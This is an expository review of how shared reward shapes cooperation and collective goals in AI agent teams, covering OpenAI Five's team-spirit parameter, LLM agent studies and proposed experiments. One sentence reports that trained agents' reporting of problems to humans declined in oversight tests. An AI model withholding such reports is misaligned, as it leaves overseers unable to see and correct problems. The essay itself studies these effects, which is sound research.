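The changes also cannot be attributed to shared reward in general, because Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with individual reward, or a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. A model that learns to complete longer projects might come to value testing and review whether its reward is individual or shared.

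The model had also learned a great deal about teamwork before it received any reward, first from human writing, which often describes lead engineers and code reviewers, and then from 38,374 examples produced by another language model. Its software defined a chief executive role and other job titles, and included a tool for reporting to superiors. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that this built-in structure and the human biases in the training text may account for many of their findings. The agents in the number task had no assigned roles, but they too began with a pretrained model and a prompt that described a shared objective.

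### Cooperation without a shared payoff

Zarov and colleagues also tested ten checkpoints in situations that were not part of training, including several in which agents had separate payoffs. If shared reward had made the agents more cooperative in general, cooperation should have risen throughout, but the results were mixed.

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Average contributions rose from 49% at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about 51%. When agents could punish each other for contributing too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% at every checkpoint.

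The trend was clearer in the Stag Hunt. Six of eight agents had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while hunting a hare brought a small guaranteed payoff. Over training, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and groups went from succeeding in nearly all of three rounds to about half. The agents wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff and their doubts about what the others would do, but not more about self-interest. Such doubts are a good reason to avoid the stag, as in the two-player version described earlier.

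Other results were mixed. When two teams could spend tokens to harm each other, the share they spent this way fell from 56% to about 2% by step 150, then rose to 10–12%. The agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. They never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited both teams. In a shared fishery, agents took close to the sustainable amount at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed.

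In the harshest test, two agents in a crew of eight had to leave a shelter and die so that the air would last for the rest. Through step 190, enough agents always left in time. At step 200, two of 30 crews ran out of air because most of the agents chosen by lot declined to leave and nobody took their place.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It held up where others could enforce it or where it brought a benefit within the game, and weakened where it depended on trust. The training reward may explain this. Agents that always receive the same reward never have to work out whether a partner can be trusted, whereas the agents in Baker's experiments with random social preferences had to do so constantly. But this doesn't explain why contributions to the public fund rose so far before they collapsed. Because there was only one training run, some of the swings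 could be chance differences between checkpoints.

In separate oversight tests, the agents' reporting of problems to humans declined persistently in two of three scenarios, but Zarov and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### Mixed rewards for language models

Other recent work combines several rewards for language-model teams, but rarely in the way that team spirit does. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) gives each agent a weighted sum of three scores, which measure how closely its output matches the coordinator's final answer, how well it did its own task, and how much it contributed to the group's solution. Changing the weights changes what an agent has to do to earn reward, but no term passes one agent's reward on to another.

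Some reward weights also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a joint reward that puts more weight on coordination early, to stop agents from sending needless messages, and more on the quality of the work later. OpenAI did roughly the opposite, rewarding individual success first and shifting towards the team's success. The order may depend on what agents can already do. A pretrained language model can write a passable paragraph before it learns to work with others, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes began by wandering around the map.

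*COSAC* (2026) comes closer to a scale from individual to collective success, but all its agents receive the same reward, so every setting corresponds to full sharing. The agents answer multiple-choice questions, and a number α sets the mixture of two scores. At α = 1, the reward is the fraction of agents that answered correctly. At α = 0, the team earns a reward only if its most common answer is right, and earns more when more agents agree on it. Lowering α therefore makes the reward depend more on agreement. If two of five agents are right and the other three agree on the same wrong answer, the reward is 0.4 at α = 1 and zero at α = 0.

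Another approach leaves each agent with its own reward and changes how it learns. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models greedy in social dilemmas when each is trained on its own objective, even if nobody intended this. Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes other agents' learning into account, instead produced agents that cooperated and punished greedy players. The silent agents in the number task fit the first finding, although their failure to speak may not count as greed.

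The closest match to team spirit is *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which varies the weight on team reward from 0 to 1 and measures how often agents look up information and pass it on. In one set of trials, agents should have started looking things up at a weight of 0.30. They did so about 1% of the time at that weight, and the rate rose sharply only between 0.50 and 0.80. At a weight of 1, they passed the information on in 14% of cases, and the team never succeeded. In another set, raising the weight from 0 to 1 increased team success by 82 percentage points.

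The late rise resembles the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where behaviour may also lag behind the point at which cooperating becomes advantageous, but the cause is probably different. The models tested include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished commercial systems that were apparently told the payoffs but not retrained. If so, the delay reflects how the models weighed a stated incentive rather than slow learning.

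The number task would suit a training experiment of this kind because success differs so much between the two extremes and messages are easy to count. With the original comparison among 32 agents, sharing a number should begin to benefit the sender at a τ slightly above 0.125. Training teams at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 could then show whether agents start sending their numbers near that point or only at a much higher τ.

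## How to tell whether a team has acquired a collective goal

A team can have a collective goal in three senses. The reward formula may give every member a reward for the team's success. The members may behave in ways that benefit the team but leave themselves worse off. Or the team may have an aim, meaning that it pursues a result for the team as a whole and finds another way to achieve it when the usual one fails.

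The formula, the behaviour and the aim can change at different times. OpenAI took only days to raise team spirit (τ) in Rerun, but the heroes' play may have shifted much later. Behaviour can also change while the formula stays the same, as in Avalon-M1, or stay the same after the formula changes, as when Baker's agents kept cooperating after he removed all reward sharing. It is hardest to tell when the aim changes, because a team that is trying to win and a team with habits that happen to win can play identical games.

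τ describes only the formula. It enters the calculation after the game has produced the rewards, and the heroes do not observe it. Suppose OpenAI had stopped training in December 2018, when τ was 1, and then set τ to 0. The heroes' rewards would have become individual overnight, but with fixed weights they would have played exactly as before, sacrifices included. Conversely, five untrained networks at τ = 1 wander around the map under a fully collective formula.

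### One problem for the whole team

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave an undemanding account of teams in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Their teams consist of members who choose different actions on different information but share a single payoff. The problem is to find the decision rules, one for each member, that make the expected payoff as large as possible:

maximise E[u(a₁, …, a₅, s)], where aᵢ = αᵢ(xᵢ)

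Here, s is the state of the world, xᵢ is what member i observes, αᵢ is its decision rule, aᵢ is the resulting action, and u is the common payoff.

OpenAI Five fits this description at τ = 1, because all five heroes then receive the same reward at every step. By this standard, the heroes of the main run had a collective goal once τ reached 1, and Rerun's heroes never had one, since τ stopped at 0.8. But the heroes in the small run where OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses also had one from their first game, when they were acting at random. Team theory therefore classifies the training task and can't be used to determine what the heroes have learned from it.

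Much of the theory is about what each member needs to know, which helps explain how one number could be enough to produce teamwork. In a 2018 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan found it interesting that "a single float is good enough", where a float is a decimal number. He had expected the heroes to need some communication, such as a report of every teammate's action at each step. He was less surprised after considering that each hero could see its teammates' positions, mana and spell timers, and so could work out what they had just done. For example, if a teammate had lost mana and one of its spells had become unavailable, it had cast that spell.

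τ therefore had only one job, which was to make helping worthwhile. The heroes got the information they needed for coordination from their observations. In Jha and colleagues' number task, by contrast, agents could not see each other's numbers, so a shared reward was useless to them until they learned to send messages.

### Reasoning as a team

Even with a shared payoff and full information, players may have several stable ways to coordinate, some better than others. In *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), the economist Michael Bacharach discussed this problem using a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose high or low. Each gets 2 points if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ.

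The players have the same interests, and both do best if both choose high. Yet a player who considers only its own choice can conclude only that high is best if its partner is more than one-third likely to choose it. A player who considers what the pair should do sees that both should choose high, and does its part. Bacharach called this team reasoning. Each member holds an aim for the team and derives its own action from that aim.

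PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, contains no such step. Suppose two copies of one network play Hi-Lo, each choosing high with probability p. Their average reward is 2p² + (1 − p)², which has a slope of 6p − 2. Training therefore raises p if it starts above 1/3 and lowers it if it starts below. Copies that start by choosing at random, with p = 1/2, learn to choose high and look like team reasoners. Copies that start by mostly choosing low, say with p = 0.2, learn to always choose low, even though they have identical weights and fully share their reward.

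Good coordination is therefore weak evidence of team reasoning. If a team stays in a poor arrangement when it could see a better one, that is stronger evidence against team reasoning. OpenAI Five's heroes did something like this when all five crowded into one lane, but τ was probably low at the time, so they may have been following only their own rewards.

### A group with attitudes of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a more demanding standard in *Group Agency* (2011). As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) summarizes it, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world and states that motivate it, and can process both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires. For example, a company can pursue a larger market share while its employees work for their wages. A fully shared reward is therefore neither necessary for a group agent nor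 sufficient, since the untrained networks at τ = 1 share their reward fully but are not a group agent.

List and Pettit argue that majority voting can give a group inconsistent attitudes. Suppose a team should attack a tower if and only if the enemy heroes are far away and its own spells are ready. One of the team's five heroes judges that both conditions hold, two judge that only the first does, and two that only the second does. Three heroes accept each condition, but only one accepts both. If the team goes by majority on every question, it believes that the enemy is far away, that its spells are ready, and that it should not attack. A group agent needs some way to resolve such conflicts, and the result may differ from what most of its members think.

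OpenAI Five has no obvious place for such a repair, because the team has no shared memory and the cross-hero pool shares only observations. The heroes also rarely needed repairs of this kind, because copies of the same network with nearly the same view of the game will mostly agree. This makes any attitude of the team hard to distinguish from the attitudes of its members. One could equally describe OpenAI Five as a single policy acting through five bodies, though the heroes' separate memories count against that description.

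A group agent normally survives a change of members. A company keeps pursuing its plans when an employee leaves, because someone else takes over the work. Similarly, if a team has a goal of its own and one hero stops doing its part, the other heroes should reorganise to cover the missing work.

### From reward to aim

All these accounts leave open whether a policy trained on a team's reward acquires what the reward measures as a goal. In the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it need not, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may learn to sit because it wants biscuits, because it wants to please its owner, or just as a response to the word "sit".

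The description fits OpenAI Five's training well. Reward determines the size and direction of each change to the weights, but the heroes do not observe their reward during a game. A hero trained at τ = 1 might have learned to help its team win, to protect whichever ally is nearest, or to perform thousands of separate manoeuvres that earned reward during training. All of these produce a high average team reward in ordinary games.

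The network's value function predicts each hero's future blended reward. Berner and colleagues note that the value function and the policy share the LSTM and the updates to it. However, the network outputs its value estimate and its actions separately, and it does not choose an action by comparing predicted rewards.

The value estimates could still help show when the network learned the new reward formula. At τ = 0.3, a hero about to collect a lot of gold should have a higher estimate than its teammates. At τ = 1, all five heroes have the same future reward, so their estimates should become almost equal once the network has learned the formula. This might happen before or after any change in how the heroes treat each other.

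Turner argues against inferring an aim from a reward formula, but this does not establish that the heroes had no aim. Months of training on the team's reward could well produce a policy that pursues the team's success flexibly, but one has to examine the policy to find out.

### Testing whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that heads right finds it 70% of the time. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the mouse starts heading left, it counts as an agent.

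The test can also distinguish an agent's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

For this test, an investigator must be able to change the rules of the game, let the system learn about the change, and observe the new policy. A trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by this standard, because it cannot adapt. Kenton and colleagues instead count the whole training process as the agent. For OpenAI Five, the test would therefore mostly recover the blended reward, which OpenAI had already written down. The heroes' memories might let them adapt somewhat within a game, but only in ways that training had prepared them for.

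Whether the test finds one agent or five depends on how the investigator draws the diagram. Kenton and colleagues group decisions together if they respond directly to the same reward variable. If the diagram has one variable for each hero's individual reward, then at any τ above zero each hero has a reason to respond to all five variables, so the method merges the heroes into one agent. If the diagram instead has one variable for each hero's blended reward, each hero responds only to its own, and the method finds five agents even at τ = 1.

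The method also requires changing one hero's decision rule while holding the others fixed, which is impossible as long as all five use the same network weights.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict what it does. For a candidate goal, they work out how a system pursuing it would act at each level of competence if it acted as randomly as that level allows. They then take the prediction score of the level that best predicts the real behaviour and subtract the score for guessing at random.

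In another mouse example, the mouse chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

The method needs the policy or records of its decisions, one or more candidate goals, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment. Its result is a matter of degree, so it suits a graded question better than a yes-or-no test does. An investigator could also compare a goal for the team with a goal for each member.

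Suppose a hero can give up 1 point to bring a teammate either 2 points or 8, and the two situations are equally common. It helps 10% of the time when the benefit is 2 and 90% of the time when the benefit is 8. Applying the formula to three candidate goals gives these scores:

| Candidate goal | Score |
|---|---|
| The hero's own reward | 0 |
| The two heroes' total reward | 0.13 |
| Own reward plus a fifth of the teammate's | 0.37 |

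The best predictions of this hero's choices come from assuming that it gives partial weight to its teammate's reward. Its individual reward doesn't help predict when it will help, because helping reduces that reward by the same amount in both situations. If the investigator repeated the measurement during training, the highest-scoring weight at each stage would show how much the hero's choices favoured its teammate. The investigator could then compare that weight with τ.

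Suppose a pair of players in the Hi-Lo game always chooses low. Each player scores the maximum of 0.69 when we judge it separately and treat its partner's choice as fixed, because low is the best reply to low. If we judge their decisions together, the pair scores only about 0.3 out of a possible 1.39, because both players would do better by choosing high. A pair that always chooses high gets the maximum either way. We can therefore use the score to detect a team whose members merely adapt to each other, but not to distinguish a group agent from individuals who each hold the team's aim.

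Full games of Dota 2 would be far too large for this calculation, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on a grid of 40 squares. When they enlarged the target area in that grid, the best policy's score fell, because more policies would have reached the target without pursuing it. For the same reason, a win against a weak opponent provides little evidence that a team is pursuing victory. The score also depends on which situations come up, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different parts of the game.

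*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that no such measure can be objective, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That is a good reason not to read a score of 0.37 as the amount of goal inside a hero. The objection matters less when comparing two models of the same decisions, although the investigator still has to choose which goals to compare.

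### Information that no single member carries

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) measures whether a group has synergy, meaning information that its members carry jointly but none carries alone. Suppose two heroes each step forward half the time, and a fight starts only when exactly one of them does. Knowing one hero's move tells you nothing about whether a fight will start, but knowing both moves tells you for certain.

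His main tests need only a record of what each member did over time and, for two of the three, a number that describes the group's state. One of them computes

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's state, Xₖ is member k's action, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive S means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the members' separate contributions can explain. To rule out coincidence, Riedl compares the result with shuffled data, in which he swaps the members' identities or shifts their actions in time.

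Riedl applied the tests to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts and found synergy under all three. Three members' guesses could reliably predict the group's next error only when the agents had personas and instructions to think about what the others might do. However, the prompts made no significant difference to how often the groups succeeded.

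The evidence is stronger for the groups taken together than for any one of them. On the test above, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would produce. It would be hard to use this test to show that a particular team has acquired a collective goal, let alone a particular checkpoint.

The formula subtracts information that members have in common once for each member. This would be a particular problem for OpenAI Five, because five copies of one network with a shared view would have a lot in common. Suppose the team's present state carries 0.8 bits of information about its next state, and each hero's action carries the same 0.3 bits. S is then 0.8 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.7, even if the heroes are also coordinating in ways that no single action reveals. Riedl's test on pairs of members avoids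 this subtraction.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends this kind of analysis for claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The analysis applies directly to the group, while the other two measures apply to it only through the investigator's choice of variables or goals. But synergy is not evidence of a common purpose. Two heroes dueling on opposite teams respond closely to each other, and their joint moves probably predict the outcome much better than either one's moves alone. Riedl himself cautions that synergy is a structural property and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

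### OpenAI Five's win and tower predictors

Berner and colleagues also looked inside the network to learn, for example, whether a hero was planning to attack a tower or just dealing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They trained small additional networks to make predictions from each hero's LSTM state. One predicted whether the team would win, and another predicted whether that hero would soon help destroy a given enemy building.

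OpenAI trained the win predictor on 30-second stretches of play. The target for the last stretch of a game was the actual result. The target for each earlier stretch was the predictor's own estimate at the end of that stretch, so information about the result gradually spread back to earlier moments.

Berner and colleagues then had successive versions of Rerun predict the winner while replaying the first game against OG. Version 5,000 could already partly distinguish the situations that lead to a win, and later versions' predictions were closer to those of the OpenAI Five version that had played the game. OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning dropped when it unexpectedly lost three heroes about five minutes in, and reached 95% after it killed three enemy heroes at about 18 minutes.

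Rerun's τ stayed at 0.3 until version 15,000. At version 5,000, a teammate's reward counted about a thirteenth as much as a hero's own. The network nevertheless already held information about the whole team's prospects. If holding this information were enough for a collective goal, Rerun would have had one long before its reward became mostly shared.

A predictor that can accurately estimate who will win does not show that the team has acquired a collective goal, because predicting a result is different from pursuing it. Berner and colleagues point out that even spectators with little experience of the game can estimate who is ahead, and a spectator may not care who wins. A selfish hero also needs this information, since it receives 5 points for a victory at any value of the team-spirit parameter τ, and gold is usually safer to collect when its team is ahead. The heroes also do not use the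 predictor when they act, so removing it after training would not change their play.

The predictor became part of a goal-directed system when OpenAI used it to choose heroes before a match. A separate program looked up the predicted chance of winning for each of 4,900,896 combinations of two teams, then picked the hero that gave its side the best chance against the strongest replies. In the first game against OG, the humans' first pick raised the estimate from 52.8% to 65.1%, and the program chose its next heroes in response. The system's goal came from the search for a high estimate, and OpenAI's programmers wrote that search by hand.

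The building predictors give more insight into how the team divided roles, because they made a separate forecast for each hero and the forecasts often differed. In several attacks during the OG game, all five heroes predicted that they would take part, and they did. In a few others, the predictions left out one or two heroes that were busy elsewhere on the map. In one episode, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower and their forecasts rose, then fell to zero when enemy heroes chased them away. In another, all five attacked a tower, then most of them left to pursue enemies who had come to defend it, and their forecasts dropped.

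The building predictors are better evidence than the win predictor of what the heroes' own training had put into their memories, because they sent no learning signal back into the main network and could use only information that was already there. The win predictor sent back a very small signal, so it may have created a little of the information it was reading.

Still, a forecast that a hero will attack a tower may be based only on the hero's position and direction. Five forecasts that fit together could come from a joint plan or from five heroes reacting to the same situation. To test whether a hero's memory holds a plan, one could alter the part of the LSTM state that the predictor uses and check whether the hero changes course. One could also block the hero's usual path to the tower and see whether it finds another.

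Berner and colleagues give forecasts about buildings only for the final system, with τ at 1. We would need the same forecasts for versions trained at a lower τ to tell whether sharing reward made the heroes' roles fit together better.

### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would train several teams under different schedules of τ, save checkpoints throughout, and test what each one has learned. Six schedules would be enough:

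- τ constant at 0, 0.3 or 1
- τ rising from 0.3 to 1 early or late in training
- τ falling from 1 to 0.3

The developers would vary only τ between runs, keeping the time horizon and all other settings the same. They would compare checkpoints at equal TrueSkill ratings as well as after equal amounts of training, because stronger players can look more cooperative just by being better at everything.

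Running each of the six schedules three times would take 18 runs. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Eighteen runs of that size would need about 2,700 petaflop/s-days, more than three times what OpenAI Five used in its entire run. A smaller game with the same mixture of solo and team rewards would be more practical.

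The first test would measure whether a hero gives up some of its own health to save one teammate. The developers would freeze the weights so that the heroes could not learn from the test, and vary how much health the hero loses and how much the teammate benefits. If behaviour closely follows the reward-sharing formula, heroes at τ = 0.3 should help only when the teammate gains at least about 13 times what they lose. At τ = 1, they should help whenever the teammate gains more than they lose.

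Some rescues also benefit the rescuer, so the developers should compare rescue rates with those of the team trained at τ = 0. Any help that team's heroes give must serve their own rewards or be a side effect of other habits, so only the difference between the teams would count as evidence of regard for teammates. The developers should also keep certain pairs of heroes on separate teams throughout training and then test whether they rescue each other, because a general aim should carry over to a new partner, while a collection of learned manoeuvres may not.

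Next, the developers would replace one hero while keeping the other four frozen. The substitute might be an equally skilled player from another run, or one that fights well but never helps anyone. Heroes that trade favours should soon stop helping the second kind, while heroes with a collective goal should keep helping it whenever that benefits the team. If the missing hero used to draw enemy attacks, the developers could check whether another hero takes over that role. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the four might have a collective goal but lack the skill to adapt.

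For the last test, the developers would resume training copies of each checkpoint on individual reward. Lasting cooperation would be weak evidence of a collective goal, because selfish players in a Stag Hunt can also keep cooperating when it earns them more reward, and a policy that almost never tries the selfish option has little chance to learn that it earns more. A more informative version would resume training only in games without enemy heroes, where the heroes compete for creeps and have nobody to rescue each other from. Once this had taught them to stop leaving gold to teammates, the developers would freeze the weights again and repeat the rescue test. If rescues had declined too, although the new training never penalised them, leaving gold and saving teammates probably came from a single disposition.

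Different kinds of learning should produce different results:

| What the heroes have learned | Rescue of an unfamiliar partner | Treatment of a teammate that never helps | Rescues after retraining on creeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | Rare | Help continues, even when it is useless | Little change |
| Trading favours | Common if the partner can return the favour | Help soon stops | Little change |
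| An aim for the team | Common whenever the team gains | Help continues when the team benefits | Fewer |

Real results would probably be harder to interpret. A network can have a general aim in some situations and only habits in others. Retraining might also reduce rescues by damaging skills that both kinds of help require. The developers could check for this damage by testing how well the retrained heroes fight for their own benefit.

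It would also be hard to tell from these tests whether an aim belongs to the team or to each of its members. If another hero takes over a missing role, the team could be a group agent, but it could equally be five heroes that each aim for the team to win. If each hero had a separate network, the developers could at least replace the members one by one and check whether the team still pursues the same result once none of the original five remains.

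Comparing the schedules would show what a collective goal depends on. If heroes begin to pass the tests at about the same τ whether it rises early or late, the amount of sharing would be the likely cause. If they pass at the same skill level under every schedule with substantial sharing, including a constant τ of 1, the goal would depend more on skill than on any change in τ. If teams whose τ fell from 1 to 0.3 keep passing while teams that stayed at 0.3 never do, the goal would also depend on the rewards a team had trained on before, so its current τ would not be enough to tell whether it has a collective goal.
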